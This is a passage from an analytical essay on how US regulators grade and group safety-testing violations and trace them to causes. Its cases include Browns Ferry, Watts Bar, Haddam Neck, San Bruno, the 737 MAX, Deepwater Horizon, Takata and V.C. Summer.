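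At a conference in April 2011, TVA accepted that it had violated its licence but disputed the significance of the failure. It blamed a manufacturing defect, undersized threads on a part inside the valve, and said it had no reason to inspect them. If the NRC had accepted this, it would have found no performance deficiency and assigned no colour. The NRC replied that adequate testing would have given TVA an opportunity to find the failure sooner, which would be true even if the threads were entirely the manufacturer's fault.

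TVA also argued that the valve would have opened in an emergency, because vibrations from the pump would have shaken the disc loose in time. It had tested this on a model of the valve, using air hammers to imitate the pump's vibrations. The NRC was not convinced, because the parts of the model were not all to the same scale, the hammers shook the metal directly whereas a pump's pulses travel through water, and TVA had based its estimate of the longest delay on a single test. In both 1974 and 2010, a disc at the plant had stuck and stayed stuck while the system was running.

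TVA rated the risk as green because operators could have cooled the core in other ways. NRC staff redid their calculation to give TVA credit for these methods, although the plant had no written procedures for them. The estimated risk fell by a factor of about eight but remained above 1 in 10,000 a year, the threshold for red. TVA's green rating implied that the risk from the same valve was at least a hundred times lower than that threshold.

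After the failure, TVA said that its October 2008 recording of the current drawn by the valve's motor showed that the disc had already come off by then. If so, the loop had worked in March 2009 with a loose disc, which supported the claim that the disc could free itself. But it also meant that TVA had held evidence of the fault for two years without noticing.

In May 2011 the NRC called the recording ambiguous, because a valve known to be intact had produced a similar one. TVA appealed in June. In August the NRC treated the same recording as evidence that the disc was detached, and said that a fuller review would probably have led TVA to the fault sooner (*Browns Ferry Red Finding and Notice of Violation*, 2011). It also criticized TVA's test procedure for lacking appropriate criteria for judging whether the test had succeeded. Each of the NRC's interpretations of the recording counted against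 TVA. Both are defensible, since a recording can be too unclear to prove that a valve worked and still be strange enough to justify opening the valve, but the NRC did not make that argument.

The NRC also changed its mind about what TVA had done wrong. In February it blamed poor design control and maintenance, and in May it blamed a failure to follow the industry's testing code. By August it had conceded that the code needed clarifying, because its own staff and industry experts disagreed about what the code required. It now blamed TVA more broadly for inadequate programmes to keep motor-driven valves working. For example, TVA had left this valve out of one testing programme because it wrongly believed that the valve never had to move for safety reasons. The finding stayed red because the colour depended on the valve's condition rather than on which of TVA's failings had caused it.

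The red finding at Browns Ferry was only the fifth in the United States in a decade, according to the Chattanooga Times Free Press' *Browns Ferry red flag will intensify scrutiny*. Nobody was harmed, and the NRC (2011) said the public had never been in danger because no accident had occurred. The main consequence for TVA was closer oversight rather than a fine, and an NRC spokesman expected more than a dozen inspectors to spend several weeks at the plant. On the severity scale, the case would look more like level II than level I, because the valve failed during a routine shutdown rather than an emergency.

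### Radiation monitoring at Palisades

The NRC judged violations in 2026 to be much less serious at Palisades, a Michigan plant that its owner, Holtec International, was preparing to restart. On two days in February, sensors detected raised levels of airborne radiation in a work area. Michigan Public's *Federal inspectors say Palisades failed to follow regulations on radiation exposure* reported that staff took some but not all of the required precautions, and that workers did not alert the radiation protection manager.

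Monitors on workers' lapels also showed raised levels. Staff reported these results as "cross-contaminated", meaning that they came from stray contamination rather than the air the workers had breathed. NRC inspectors objected that nobody had evaluated the data and that the plant's procedures did not describe any such process. Like the engineer who blamed ice for the sticking valves, the Palisades staff may have been right, but they had not checked their explanation.

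The inspectors judged both violations to be of very low safety significance and proposed no penalty. The first involved work with high levels of alpha contamination, which is dangerous mainly when people breathe it in or swallow it. The NRC recorded this violation as a green finding and a "non-cited violation". A company does not have to reply in writing to a non-cited violation, but it must restore compliance within a reasonable time and take steps to prevent a recurrence.

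The company said some workers had received higher doses than expected but that none had approached the legal limit. If that is right, green seems a fair grade for the harm. However, the grade depends on the doses having been measured properly, and the measurements were part of what had gone wrong.

In August 2026, the NRC stopped letting inspectors grade a finding above green on the ground of a "compromised ability to assess dose" (*Change Notice 26-035*, 2026). That condition now indicates only that a problem is more than minor.

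### How OSHA and the FAA grade violations

OSHA's main classes of violation are other-than-serious, serious, repeat and wilful. A violation is serious if there is a substantial probability that an accident resulting from it would cause death or serious physical harm, even if such an accident is unlikely. An employer has a defence if it did not know about the violation and could not have discovered it with reasonable diligence.

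A repeat violation closely resembles an earlier violation by the same employer, and a wilful violation involves intentional disregard for the law or plain indifference to workers' safety. An employer that fails to correct a violation by the deadline faces a separate penalty. OSHA does not normally issue citations for technical breaches that have no direct bearing on safety.

Suppose a chemical plant skips the required test of a relief valve for three years and nobody gets hurt. OSHA can still call this serious without showing that the valve was broken, because a vessel that bursts could easily kill someone. At a reactor, NRC staff would look for a faulty valve or some other effect on risk. If the valve was sound, the finding would probably be green or minor. Under the NRC's severity levels, an inspector would also look at potential consequences, and a skipped test on a sound valve would probably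 be level IV or minor unless someone had skipped it wilfully.

The FAA bases a penalty on severity and culpability. Severity reflects the general safety risk of that type of violation, while culpability depends on whether the person or company was careless, reckless or acted intentionally. Together they set a range, and officials choose a figure within it based on the circumstances, including how much danger the violation created. An airline that flies a plane without a required inspection commits the same type of violation whether a mechanic later finds a crack or finds the plane in perfect condition, though the plane's good condition can lower the penalty. The FAA handles many honest mistakes with advice or training instead of a penalty.

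### Does grading by outcome reward luck?

Suppose two plants skip the same test on the same kind of valve and both valves get stuck, but only one plant has an emergency. That plant has committed a level I violation and the other has probably committed a level II or III, even though the managers behaved identically. Philosophers call this problem moral luck. It seems unfair, and it may also be bad for safety, because the lucky plant gets a milder warning about the same dangerous practice.

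There are still reasons to give outcomes some weight. An accident is evidence that the practice was dangerous, and it is much harder to dispute than a calculation. The NRC and TVA took almost ten months to settle how much weight to give a hypothetical accident.

Considering potential consequences answers much of the objection. The valve at Browns Ferry hurt nobody, but TVA still received the worst grade available. OSHA can likewise classify a violation as serious when nobody has been injured. But penalties still depend partly on luck. The NRC considers fines for reactor violations that have actual consequences, but normally imposes none for violations that receive only a colour grade. Under OSHA's statute, an employer who wilfully violates a safety standard commits a crime only if a worker dies as a result.

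A deeper problem is that the colours measure the condition of the equipment rather than the quality of the testing. If TVA had run the same inadequate tests on a valve whose disc was firmly attached, the tests would have added no measurable risk from that valve, and there would have been no red finding. Grading by potential consequences keeps the grade from depending on whether an emergency happens to occur, but it still depends on whether the bad test happens to be hiding a defect.

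A regulator could correct for this by grading a test according to the defects it could have missed. The FAA comes closest to this, because it starts from the type of violation. Inspectors would have to make more judgements about faults that never existed, and the NRC has been trying to reduce that sort of subjectivity. But where the first undetected fault could cause a disaster, correcting a bad test while the valve still works would be worth some disputed grades. The NRC already takes this approach to forgery. A technician who invents test results has typically committed at least a level III violation, even if every valve turns out to be sound.

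## How several violations are grouped into one case

The NRC grades violations one at a time, but a single failure of testing usually breaks several rules. Separate rules cover writing a test procedure, following it, judging the result, keeping the equipment in working order and reporting accurately to the regulator. A mistake at one stage tends to affect the rest.

The technician who let the relief valve thaw before its cold test and the engineer who blamed ice for the sticking broke several rules between them. If the plant then ran for months with valves that could stick shut, and told the NRC the valves worked, an inspector could cite four or five violations, all arising from one stiff seal. The NRC can combine them into what it calls a "problem" and sanction them together.

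### What counts as a problem

Under the NRC's *Enforcement Manual* (2024), staff should group violations only if they are closely related, for instance because one caused another or because all bear directly on the same event. One of the NRC's examples is inadequate testing that leaves equipment unable to work. Grouping is meant to show the company and the public that the violations were parts of one failure.

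A problem takes the severity level of its worst violation, so five level IV violations cannot add up to level III. Staff may still respond to a cluster of small violations with more inspections or a meeting with managers. They calculate a penalty for each violation of level III or above, but the total fine for the problem cannot exceed the penalty for its most serious violation.

When a company breaks the same rule repeatedly, such as when its technicians thaw valves before twelve different trials, staff normally issue one citation with three to five examples, provided that similar repairs would fix all the breaches. Each example must be serious enough to stand alone as a level IV violation. Staff may cite the examples separately if they had different causes or if, say, only one was wilful.

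The NRC normally delays action on lesser violations until it has reached a decision on the serious violation they relate to. The company's account may show that the violations belong together, or that a seemingly trivial lapse contributed to the event.

"Problem" is an awkward name for a group of violations because engineers also use it for whatever is wrong with the plant. In July 2026 the NRC revised the manual to distinguish the two meanings. The stiff seal is an underlying issue, whereas a "Severity Level II problem" is an enforcement outcome. The NRC's list of changes includes no new criteria for grouping.

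### What grouping does to a fine

Suppose NRC inspectors find four violations in the valve case. For an extended period, the valves could not have done their job, which is a level II violation. The thawed trial, the ignored warning and the inaccurate report are each level III. Nobody acted wilfully, and the plant corrects everything promptly and thoroughly. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all four violations get severity levels rather than colours. Assume too that the base penalties are those the NRC used in 2020, $240,000 for level II and $150,000 for level III.

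| | No serious violation in the past two years | A serious violation in the past two years |
|---|---|---|
| Level II violation | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Three level III violations | $0 | $450,000 |
| Total if sanctioned separately | $240,000 | $690,000 |
| Total as one problem | $240,000 | $240,000 |

The plant pays the base amount for the level II violation because inspectors found it first. If the plant has a clean record, it can avoid a fine for the level III violations just by correcting them promptly. A plant with a recent serious violation would avoid the fine only if it had also found them itself.

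Grouping therefore saves the first plant nothing and the second plant $450,000. It is odd that the ordinary calculation gives the larger discount to the plant that has already had a warning, though the NRC can use its discretion to raise a fine.

A plant that finds and promptly fixes its own level II violation may owe no fine for it. Read literally, the ceiling would then also cancel the fine for a wilful level III violation in the same group. Staff could avoid this by leaving the wilful violation out of the group, since the manual lets them judge whether grouping would send the right message.

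### Watts Bar

TVA, the owner of Browns Ferry, also runs the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. On 11 November 2015, operators there were starting up Unit 1 after maintenance. The normal route for draining excess water from the reactor's cooling system was out of service, so they relied on a backup route without confirming that it could drain enough water. Over the next 80 minutes, the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure, rose from about 45 to 79 percent. The operators regained control by opening another route, but nobody recorded the episode in the control room log.

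This was mainly an operating failure, although relying on an unchecked backup is similar to skipping a test. The case is useful because the NRC explained in writing how it grouped the violations and then undid the grouping.

In March 2020 the NRC notified TVA of twelve apparent violations. The NRC's *Summary of Resolution of Apparent Violations* records that it cited five of them after a conference in July. It referred two more to an ordinary inspection report. TVA had denied that the remaining five were violations. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2020) proposed fines of $903,471. Eight months later, its *Revised Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2021) reduced the total to $303,471.

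| Violation | What happened | November 2020 | July 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Operators pressed on with the startup despite their uncertainty | Level III, no fine | Level III, no fine |
| B | Operators opened a drainage route without first starting its pump | Level III problem with C, $300,000 | Green, no fine |
| C | Operators failed to log the event | Level III problem with B, $300,000 | Level III, no fine |
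| D | The shift manager gave investigators incomplete and inaccurate information | Level II, $303,471 | Level II, $303,471 |
| E | A manager changed the startup procedure as though the change were a minor edit | Level III, $300,000 | Green, no fine |

The NRC imposed a single $300,000 fine for B and C. It grouped them because both were directly related to the rise in water level, and because the missing log entries should have recorded many of the actions in B. It cited A separately, although A concerned the same startup and had led directly to the rise. A would also have met the manual's criteria for grouping, so staff evidently have considerable discretion.

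Grouping B and C did not save TVA any money. By the NRC's reasoning, C alone would have brought no penalty, because TVA had taken adequate corrective action and the agency had decided not to count wilfulness against it. B alone would have brought a penalty of $300,000, twice the base amount, because TVA had neither found the violation nor done enough to address its wilful aspect. The penalty for the two together was also $300,000. But the NRC's letter was confusing, because the agency gave TVA credit for correcting C and then denied it credit for the combined problem, which included C.

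TVA accepted that B, C and E had occurred but denied that anyone had acted wilfully. It denied A, arguing that its instructions on cautious decision-making were not enforceable requirements. NRC staff rejected that argument in their *Evaluation of Violations After TVA Response*, because Criterion V makes a plant's procedures for safety-related work binding. They upheld all five violations but found too little evidence that B, C or E was wilful. They also separated B and C to make the assessment clearer.

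The fine fell because B and E were no longer considered wilful, not because the violations were separated. The NRC could then grade B and E by colour, and green findings carry no fine, which removed $600,000. D stayed as it was because TVA did not contest it. Twice the base amount for D would have been $480,000, but the law capped the fine for a violation lasting a single day at $303,471.

The NRC had already recorded B and C as two non-cited violations in April 2016, and it reopened them after its investigation.

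Grouping probably limited the total in another TVA case. In October 2020 the NRC imposed a $606,942 fine over alleged retaliation against two people, according to its *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action*. The NRC grouped four violations into two problems, and the fine was exactly twice the single-day maximum. Four separate fines at that rate would have exceeded $1.2 million. TVA asked for a hearing, and the NRC later withdrew the action.

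### Haddam Neck and the missed opportunity

The NRC has also grouped violations by the part of the company that failed. In May 1997, the NRC (1997) proposed a $650,000 fine against Northeast Utilities for more than 70 alleged violations at its Haddam Neck plant in Connecticut. It was the sixth largest fine the agency had ever proposed.

The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997) divided the violations that carried fines into three level II problems.

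- Poor engineering programmes cost $200,000. This problem contained 45 violations, including faulty calculations, missing safety evaluations and faults that staff had left uncorrected.
- Three breaches of the plant's operating limits cost $150,000. In each case, poor engineering had left safety equipment unable to do its job.
- A nitrogen leak cost $300,000. Gas had pushed water out of the reactor vessel for about four days before operators noticed. The NRC charged $25,000 a day for six days of inadequate response by managers.

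The NRC based the first fine on three areas of engineering, charging $50,000 for each, rather than adding up 45 separate penalties. It charged another $50,000 for one particularly bad violation, which began with a flaw in testing. The company had calculated that an emergency cooling pump would deliver 3,810 gallons a minute to the reactor, but the flow could be as low as 3,540, well below what the plant's safety analysis assumed. The NRC said the company had failed to carry the requirements of the design into its test programme. The company discussed the matter with the NRC at a conference in February 1996, but in April inspectors found that it had not started on any of the 19 corrective actions its own investigators had recommended.

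The extra $50,000 was for that inaction rather than for the original calculation. This seems fair, since the company made a second, less excusable mistake after it knew about the first.

Missing a chance to find a fault can be a separate violation, as it was with another fault at Haddam Neck. A screen was supposed to keep debris out of the emergency cooling system during an accident. The plant's analysis assumed the screen's holes were 0.375 inches wide, but they were 0.5 inches. In February 1996, after a similar discovery at another reactor, staff evaluated the screen but missed the difference. They discovered it in July, along with a gap three inches by two feet. The NRC cited the failed evaluation in the first problem and the unreliable cooling system in the second.

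The bad screen and the failure to notice it in an evaluation were different violations, because a plant can have a bad screen without having overlooked it. Citing both would be double counting only if the company paid twice for the same lapse. The failed evaluation was one of ten violations in an area with a flat $50,000 charge, so leaving it out would probably not have changed the total.

Staff are more likely to count a missed check twice if they cite it as a violation and also use it as a reason to give the company less credit for finding the fault. The ceiling on a problem's fine doesn't prevent this, because even if the missed check adds no penalty of its own, the loss of credit can raise the fine for the main violation. Staff therefore need to decide, before they calculate the fine, whether to treat the missed check as a violation or as a reason to reduce credit.

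The same concern can arise between cases. The NRC later declined to propose a fine for a contamination event at Haddam Neck, partly because an earlier $650,000 fine had already addressed the plant's generally poor performance during that period.

### One citation or forty

OSHA inspectors can also list several violations that create a single hazard as one item with one penalty. They can treat several lesser violations as one serious violation if the combination could kill or badly injure someone. The NRC would not allow this because it bans adding up severity levels.

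OSHA can also cite each instance of a violation separately, with a penalty for each machine, worker or entry into a tank. It long reserved this method for the most flagrant wilful violations, but in 2023 it extended it to some serious violations, including certain breaches of the rules on falls, trenches and machine guards.

The number of violations depends heavily on how the rule is worded. A plant that skips the annual test on forty valves commits one violation if the rule requires it to "have a test programme", but forty if the rule requires it to "test each valve". A regulator can instead count by day, as the NRC did with the nitrogen leak, which multiplies the fine by the number of days the violation lasts.

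### Is grouping a good idea?

Grouping violations is a sensible way to find out what went wrong. A company that answered 45 engineering citations one by one might correct 45 documents without changing how its engineers check their calculations. Grouping also keeps fines from depending too heavily on how finely the rules are divided. For example, the duties to follow a test procedure and to test under suitable conditions appear in different criteria, but that separation doesn't make a plant more dangerous.

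Grouping violations can hide how many safeguards failed. Nuclear safety depends on several layers of protection, so that an engineer can catch a technician's mistake and an auditor can catch the engineer's. A fault that all three miss is much more worrying than one careless technician, yet the group's severity level reflects only the worst violation. To reduce this loss of information, the NRC tells staff to discuss, in the letter to the company, the significance of every violation. Few people outside the industry will read the letter, though, and many will see only the severity level and the fine.

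The ban on adding up severity levels has a similar drawback. It protects companies from having many trivial lapses treated as a serious case, but small lapses in different safeguards can be dangerous in combination. In 1997 the NRC classified two violations from an emergency exercise at Haddam Neck "in the aggregate" as a level III problem. Under the 2024 manual it could do that only if at least one of them reached level III alone.

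The ceiling on fines is harder to defend, because once a company faces a penalty for one serious violation, further violations that are part of the same problem may cost it nothing extra. This weakens its financial incentive to maintain the backup checks. A modest surcharge for each additional safeguard that failed independently would restore some of that incentive without multiplying the whole fine, though staff would still have to decide which failures were independent. The engineer who blamed ice might have judged the result differently if the technician had told him about the hour on the bench.

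## How inadequate testing comes to be named as a cause

Before investigators can call inadequate testing a cause of an accident, they have to connect it to the harm. A list of violations shows which rules a company broke but may not explain why a dangerous fault got past the tests. For example, a plant can skip a test on a valve that later fails for an unrelated reason.

### From the broken part to the missing test

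Suppose a vessel bursts on a freezing night because its relief valve stuck shut. Investigators first work out how the valve failed, because otherwise they could easily blame the wrong test. They take the valve apart, find that the seal has stiffened, and confirm in a laboratory that a seal in this condition can hold the valve closed.

Investigators then ask whether an adequate test would have revealed the fault in time. A trial at −20°C would probably have exposed a valve seal that stiffened in the cold even when new. But if the rubber stiffened only after five winters, a cold trial of a new valve would not have revealed the fault. Skipping a required trial would still be a violation, but it would not have caused the burst. Similarly, a test not due until March could not have prevented an accident in January.

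If a test would have found the fault, investigators ask whether anyone should have done it. A rule may have required it, or the company may have had another good reason to test, such as a valve that had stuck before. Sometimes there was no such reason. NRC's *Virgil C. Summer* (2022) describes a transformer fault that led operators to shut down a reactor in South Carolina. Inspectors decided that the company could not reasonably have foreseen or corrected the cause of the fault, and recorded no violation.

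Finally, investigators ask why nobody did the test, or why nobody acted on its result. A checklist might be enough if the technician forgot, but it will not help if a manager cancelled the cold trials to save money. In that case, investigators will want to know who approved the budget. They could keep asking why for a long time, so they have to decide where to stop.

Hindsight makes most of these questions look easier than they were. After the burst, everyone knows which valve failed and in what weather, so the cold trial seems an obvious precaution. The people who wrote the test plan may have had two hundred valves to consider and no particular reason to worry about this one.

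### Kinds of cause

Investigators often separate direct, contributing and underlying causes, though agencies define these terms slightly differently. In the valve case, the direct cause is the stiff seal that held the valve shut. A contributing cause, such as a pressure alarm that staff had switched off, makes an accident more likely or more harmful but could not have produced it alone. The underlying cause is what the company must correct to stop the failure from happening again. It might be that nobody in the design office checks whether purchased parts can withstand the cold.

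Many engineers call this the root cause. The NRC's Enforcement Manual also used that term until July 2026, when the NRC replaced it with "underlying cause", listing this as a minor change to standardize language. The new term may be an improvement, because "root" suggests that every failure has a single origin. But the notice mentions no new method for finding causes, and the old term remains common. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC issues white safety finding to V.C. Summer* reported that the plant would stay under closer oversight until inspectors had verified the "root cause" of its latest problems.

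An investigator's finding of cause also differs from a regulator's finding of a violation. The NTSB determines the "probable cause" of an accident and often lists contributing causes separately. It can name anything that helped cause the accident, including a lawful practice or a bad regulation. US law also bars people who sue for damages from using NTSB reports as evidence, which makes it easier for the board to name causes without deciding who should pay.

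### San Bruno

On 9 September 2010, a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) gas pipeline ruptured under a neighbourhood in San Bruno, California. The gas caught fire, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011) traced the rupture to a badly welded section of pipe that PG&E had installed in 1956. The weld had a visible flaw, which grew over the decades. It gave way when poorly planned electrical work at a terminal raised the pressure.

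In 1961 California began requiring a high-pressure water test for new pipelines in populated areas, and the federal government did so in 1970. The test pressure was one and a half times the maximum operating pressure, so this line, with a maximum of 400 pounds per square inch, would have been tested at 600. But both governments exempted existing pipelines. Under the federal exemption, an operator could set an old line's limit at the highest pressure it had run at in the previous five years.

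The NTSB concluded that, without the exemptions, PG&E would have tested the line and the test would probably have exposed the defective pipe. It could not establish why federal officials had thought their exemption justified. They added it at the last stage of writing the rule, without public comment. Another agency had warned that the proposed standard would stop thousands of miles of older pipeline from running at existing pressures, which was at least as good a reason to test those pipes as to exempt them.

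PG&E also took advantage of a related rule, which let operators assume that manufacturing defects were stable, and leave them unexamined, as long as the pressure stayed below its highest level of the preceding five years. PG&E raised the pressure to 400 pounds in 2003 and again in 2008 to keep that level high. This let it keep checking the line only for external corrosion and avoid weld inspections that it might otherwise have had to do. A federal official testified that the rule was never meant to be used this way. The rule's assumption was also unsound, because studies had found that such defects could be considered stable only after a test to at least 1.25 times the maximum operating pressure.

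The NTSB named PG&E's poor quality control in 1956 and its inadequate programme for finding defective pipe as the probable cause. It listed the exemptions and the California Public Utilities Commission's failure to notice how weak the programme was as contributing causes. The commission had audited the programme in 2005 and 2010 but missed nearly all the problems, many of which the NTSB thought should have been easy to detect. The board's chairman, Deborah Hersman, said regulators had placed "a blind trust" in the companies they oversaw (NBC San Diego, *NTSB Faults PG&E for San Bruno*).

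The exemptions made it harder to punish PG&E for the missing test. When the company laid the pipe in 1956, pressure testing was only a voluntary industry standard. The commission's safety staff still included the missing test in their case, relying partly on a California law that requires utilities to provide safe service and facilities. CPUC's *Presiding Officer's Decision* (2014) held that this law created a safety obligation and found 32 violations in the construction and operation of the pipeline. PG&E appealed, arguing among other things that some of the findings depended on hindsight.

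The commission kept this case separate from two others, one on PG&E's records and one on its failure to classify pipelines correctly in populated areas, but decided the penalties for all three together. CPUC (2015) counted 2,425 violations and set out $1.6 billion in penalties and remedies, including a $300 million fine and $850 million of safety improvements paid for by shareholders. It noted that some of the later violations had kept PG&E from finding or correcting earlier ones. When the commission approved the penalty in April 2015, its president, Michael Picker, acknowledged the agency's part in the disaster, saying "The CPUC failed to keep vigilant," according to Courthouse News.

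California ended the exemption long before it penalized PG&E. In June 2011 the commission ordered PG&E and other operators to test or replace pipelines that had never had a proper pressure test. The NTSB asked PHMSA to end the exemption nationwide, because more than half of the country's onshore gas transmission pipelines were older than the 1970 rule. PHMSA adopted a narrower requirement in 2019, with deadlines running to 2035.

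### The 737 MAX crashes

San Bruno's pipeline never had the test it needed, but Boeing did test the system that brought down two of its 737 MAX aircraft. The planes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down. The pilots pulled the nose back up, but MCAS pushed it down again.

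Boeing had used a simulator to study how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake. In a September 2019 report on Boeing's assumptions, the NTSB found that these tests had reproduced the unwanted movement but not the faulty sensor that might cause it. On the real flights, the sensor also set off several other warnings, so the airline crews had to work out what was wrong amid conflicting alarms. Because Boeing's test pilots had faced one clear problem, the tests could not have shown how dangerous that situation would be.

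Boeing also had a warning from its own testing. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. The House transportation committee, which reported this in 2020, noted that federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds.

Indonesia's investigators named nine factors that contributed to the crash, and listed them in chronological order to avoid ranking them. One was that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond followed industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong. Although this finding does much to explain the crash, it is a weak basis for a fine, because a company that uses the response time in official guidance can reasonably say it did what the regulator expected.

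The FAA accepted those assumptions, so it bears some of the responsibility. It had also delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. The House committee blamed the FAA's poor oversight as well as Boeing's engineering and secrecy. In December 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegated work and on what manufacturers must disclose about critical systems.

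The FAA grounded the planes for 20 months, and Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare readings from two sensors. The main criminal case, however, concerned what Boeing had told the FAA. In January 2021 prosecutors charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the government, saying that two of its technical pilots had misled officials about MCAS while the FAA was deciding what training pilots would need. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. Most of the money was compensation for airlines. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots in 2022, and a judge dismissed the charge against Boeing in November 2025 after the government reached a new agreement with the company.

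The charge fitted the evidence of deception, but it did not cover the unrealistic simulator tests. Even if Boeing had told the FAA everything it knew about MCAS, neither would have known how a crew would cope with the software and the other alarms together, because nobody had tested that combination.

### Deepwater Horizon

The crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, carried out the most important test but misread the result. The rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers and starting the largest marine oil spill in US history. BP was in charge of the well and had hired the rig from Transocean. Another contractor, Halliburton, had pumped cement into the bottom of the well to keep oil and gas out, and the cement failed.

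The cement contained nitrogen bubbles, and several of Halliburton's laboratory tests on similar mixtures had suggested that the foam was unstable. A presidential commission found in its report, *Deep Water* (2011), that Halliburton had sent BP one of these results in March, but neither company acted on it. A later test was more favourable, though Halliburton may have pumped the cement before it had the result.

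On the day of the explosion, the crew did a negative pressure test to check whether the well was sealed. They lowered the pressure inside the well and watched to see if it rose again, which would suggest that oil or gas was leaking in. The pressure in the drill pipe rose to about 1,400 pounds per square inch. When the crew checked a second line into the well, nothing flowed out. They decided that heavy drilling fluid was distorting the first reading and declared the test a success, although both lines should have shown no pressure if the well was sealed.

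At the time, neither government regulations nor industry standards required a negative pressure test or explained how to judge the result. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, also collected revenue from the oil companies it oversaw. The commission criticized this arrangement and the agency's lack of technical expertise. The government made the test compulsory in October 2010 and later split the agency's work between separate bodies, including BSEE.

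The government's joint investigation named the failure of the cement barrier as the central cause of the blowout. In October 2011 BSEE cited the three companies for 15 violations, many for breaching broad duties such as keeping the well under control. The agency could enforce these duties even though its predecessor had not required the test that the crew misread.

The criminal case focused much more on that test. In 2012 BP pleaded guilty to the manslaughter of the 11 workers, admitting that its two supervisors on the rig had been negligent in handling the pressure test. It agreed to pay $4 billion to settle this and other criminal charges. Prosecutors also charged the two supervisors with manslaughter but dropped those charges in 2015.

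I think the test deserved this attention, because a correct reading could still have led the crew to close the well. But others had already missed the problem with the cement. The two supervisors were interpreting a difficult result without an agreed procedure, and replacing them would not have given the next crew a better one.

### Takata's airbags

Takata, a Japanese company, supplied airbags to many of the world's largest carmakers. Some of its inflators exploded in crashes and threw pieces of metal at the people in the car. These explosions have killed more than two dozen people in the United States, where carmakers recalled about 67 million inflators.

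A group of carmakers hired an engineering company, Orbital ATK, to find out why the inflators had ruptured. The company reported in 2016 that three conditions together caused the ruptures: the inflators used ammonium nitrate as a propellant without a drying agent, their housings could let in moisture, and they had gone through years of temperature changes in humid climates.

Takata had also falsified its test results. When it pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2017, it admitted giving carmakers false reports about its inflators, starting around 2000. Prosecutors said it had concealed test failures, including ruptures.

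The false reports are best described as a contributing cause of the deaths. Many inflators became dangerous only after years in a hot, humid place, and a test on a new inflator would not have reproduced that damage. But accurate results might still have led the carmakers to reject the design or demand tests on older inflators.

US rules left much of the testing to the companies. Manufacturers certify their own compliance with NHTSA's standards, and the carmakers' specifications governed most inflator testing. NHTSA opened an inquiry in 2009 into whether Honda had recalled cars with Takata inflators quickly and widely enough, but closed it in 2010 without requiring a larger recall.

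In November 2015 NHTSA imposed a penalty of up to $200 million on Takata for failing to report the defect in its inflators in time and for giving the agency incomplete or inaccurate information. Takata had to pay $70 million and would owe the rest if it broke the agreement. It also had to stop making inflators with the suspect propellant, and to recall those already in cars unless it could show they were safe. The criminal settlement came to $1 billion, of which $850 million was for the carmakers Takata had deceived.

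### The diesel generator at V.C. Summer

The V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina has two diesel generators that supply emergency power if the plant loses outside electricity. In January 2022 the plant's operator, Dominion Energy, serviced one of them. When staff tested the generator on 15 January, its power output swung up and down. They found a loose speed sensor and reattached it. In the required test the next day, the output still fluctuated, though less than before. The generator met all the written criteria, and the shift manager declared it fit for use.

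The operators told the plant's engineers about the fluctuations, but recommended only watching for a trend in future tests. According to the NRC, nobody recorded the problem in the plant's corrective action programme. The fluctuations were worse at the next monthly test, on 9 February. The generator again met the criteria, but an engineer who studied the data was no longer confident that it would work in an emergency, and staff took it out of service. They found a broken pin in the connector to the governor, the device that controls the engine's speed. The NRC concluded that the generator had been out of order from 16 January to 11 February, although the plant's licence allowed only 72 hours.

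Dominion Energy South Carolina disputed this in its *Response to an Apparent Violation* (2022). It said the shift manager had reasonably attributed the remaining fluctuations to winter weather disturbing the power grid, and perhaps to air in the governor after maintenance. The NRC had relied on a graph from the plant's computer, but the graph was not part of the test and the manager did not have to review it. Consultants hired by Dominion also calculated that the generator would have done its job despite the broken pin. It had run for about nine hours in total without the pin separating completely.

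These are reasonable arguments about how dangerous the fault was, but they do not justify the decision on 16 January. Nobody had done the consultants' calculation by then, and staff had found a real fault in the same generator a day earlier. Winter weather was a plausible explanation, as ice was for the sticking valves, but the plant could have checked whether it was the right one.

The written criteria were also part of the problem. One required the generator's power to stay within a certain range for an hour but used ten-minute averages, so brief swings above and below the target could largely cancel out. The staff followed the procedure, so the NRC cited Dominion under Criterion XVI for failing to identify and correct the fault.

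The NRC gave the finding a white grade in October 2022. By then, Dominion had worked out why the pin broke. A soldered joint had cracked from repeated stress because the wires attached to it were unsupported. The company replaced the connectors on both generators and planned to add supports. Dominion Energy South Carolina's *Reply to a Notice of Violation* (2022) described a second inquiry, which began on 27 October, into why staff had failed to identify the problem after the January test. The inquiry would consider human performance, the organization and the plant's safety culture.

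If Dominion had stopped after the first inquiry, it would have had a better connector but might have explained away the next strange result in the same way. The company also planned to track fluctuations in future tests and set limits that would prompt staff to act. It classed this as an enhancement rather than a corrective action, though this change was probably the most likely to catch a similar fault.

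### Can investigators find the real cause?

Safety researchers have criticized this kind of analysis for decades. *The problem with root cause analysis* (2017), by Mohammad Farhad Peerally and colleagues, examines its use in hospitals. The paper argues that the name encourages investigators to look for a single cause, and that inquiries often lead to weak remedies. An investigator may stop at a cause that is convenient to fix. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug, for example, the hospital can retrain the nurse within days, whereas redesigning the labels would involve the manufacturer and having more nurses on the ward would cost money every year.

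Nuclear investigations can have the same weakness. Clark (2026) quotes an expert review of one such investigation, into a fuel failure in 2021. The reviewers thought the operator's repairs would probably prevent the same event from recurring, but found that the investigation's conclusions were not deep enough to identify the "underlying organizational or cultural drivers". This distinction is useful because an operator can fix the fault it has found and leave in place the conditions that will produce a different one. Clark was writing for a company that sells training in root cause analysis and so has an interest in making such investigations look difficult.

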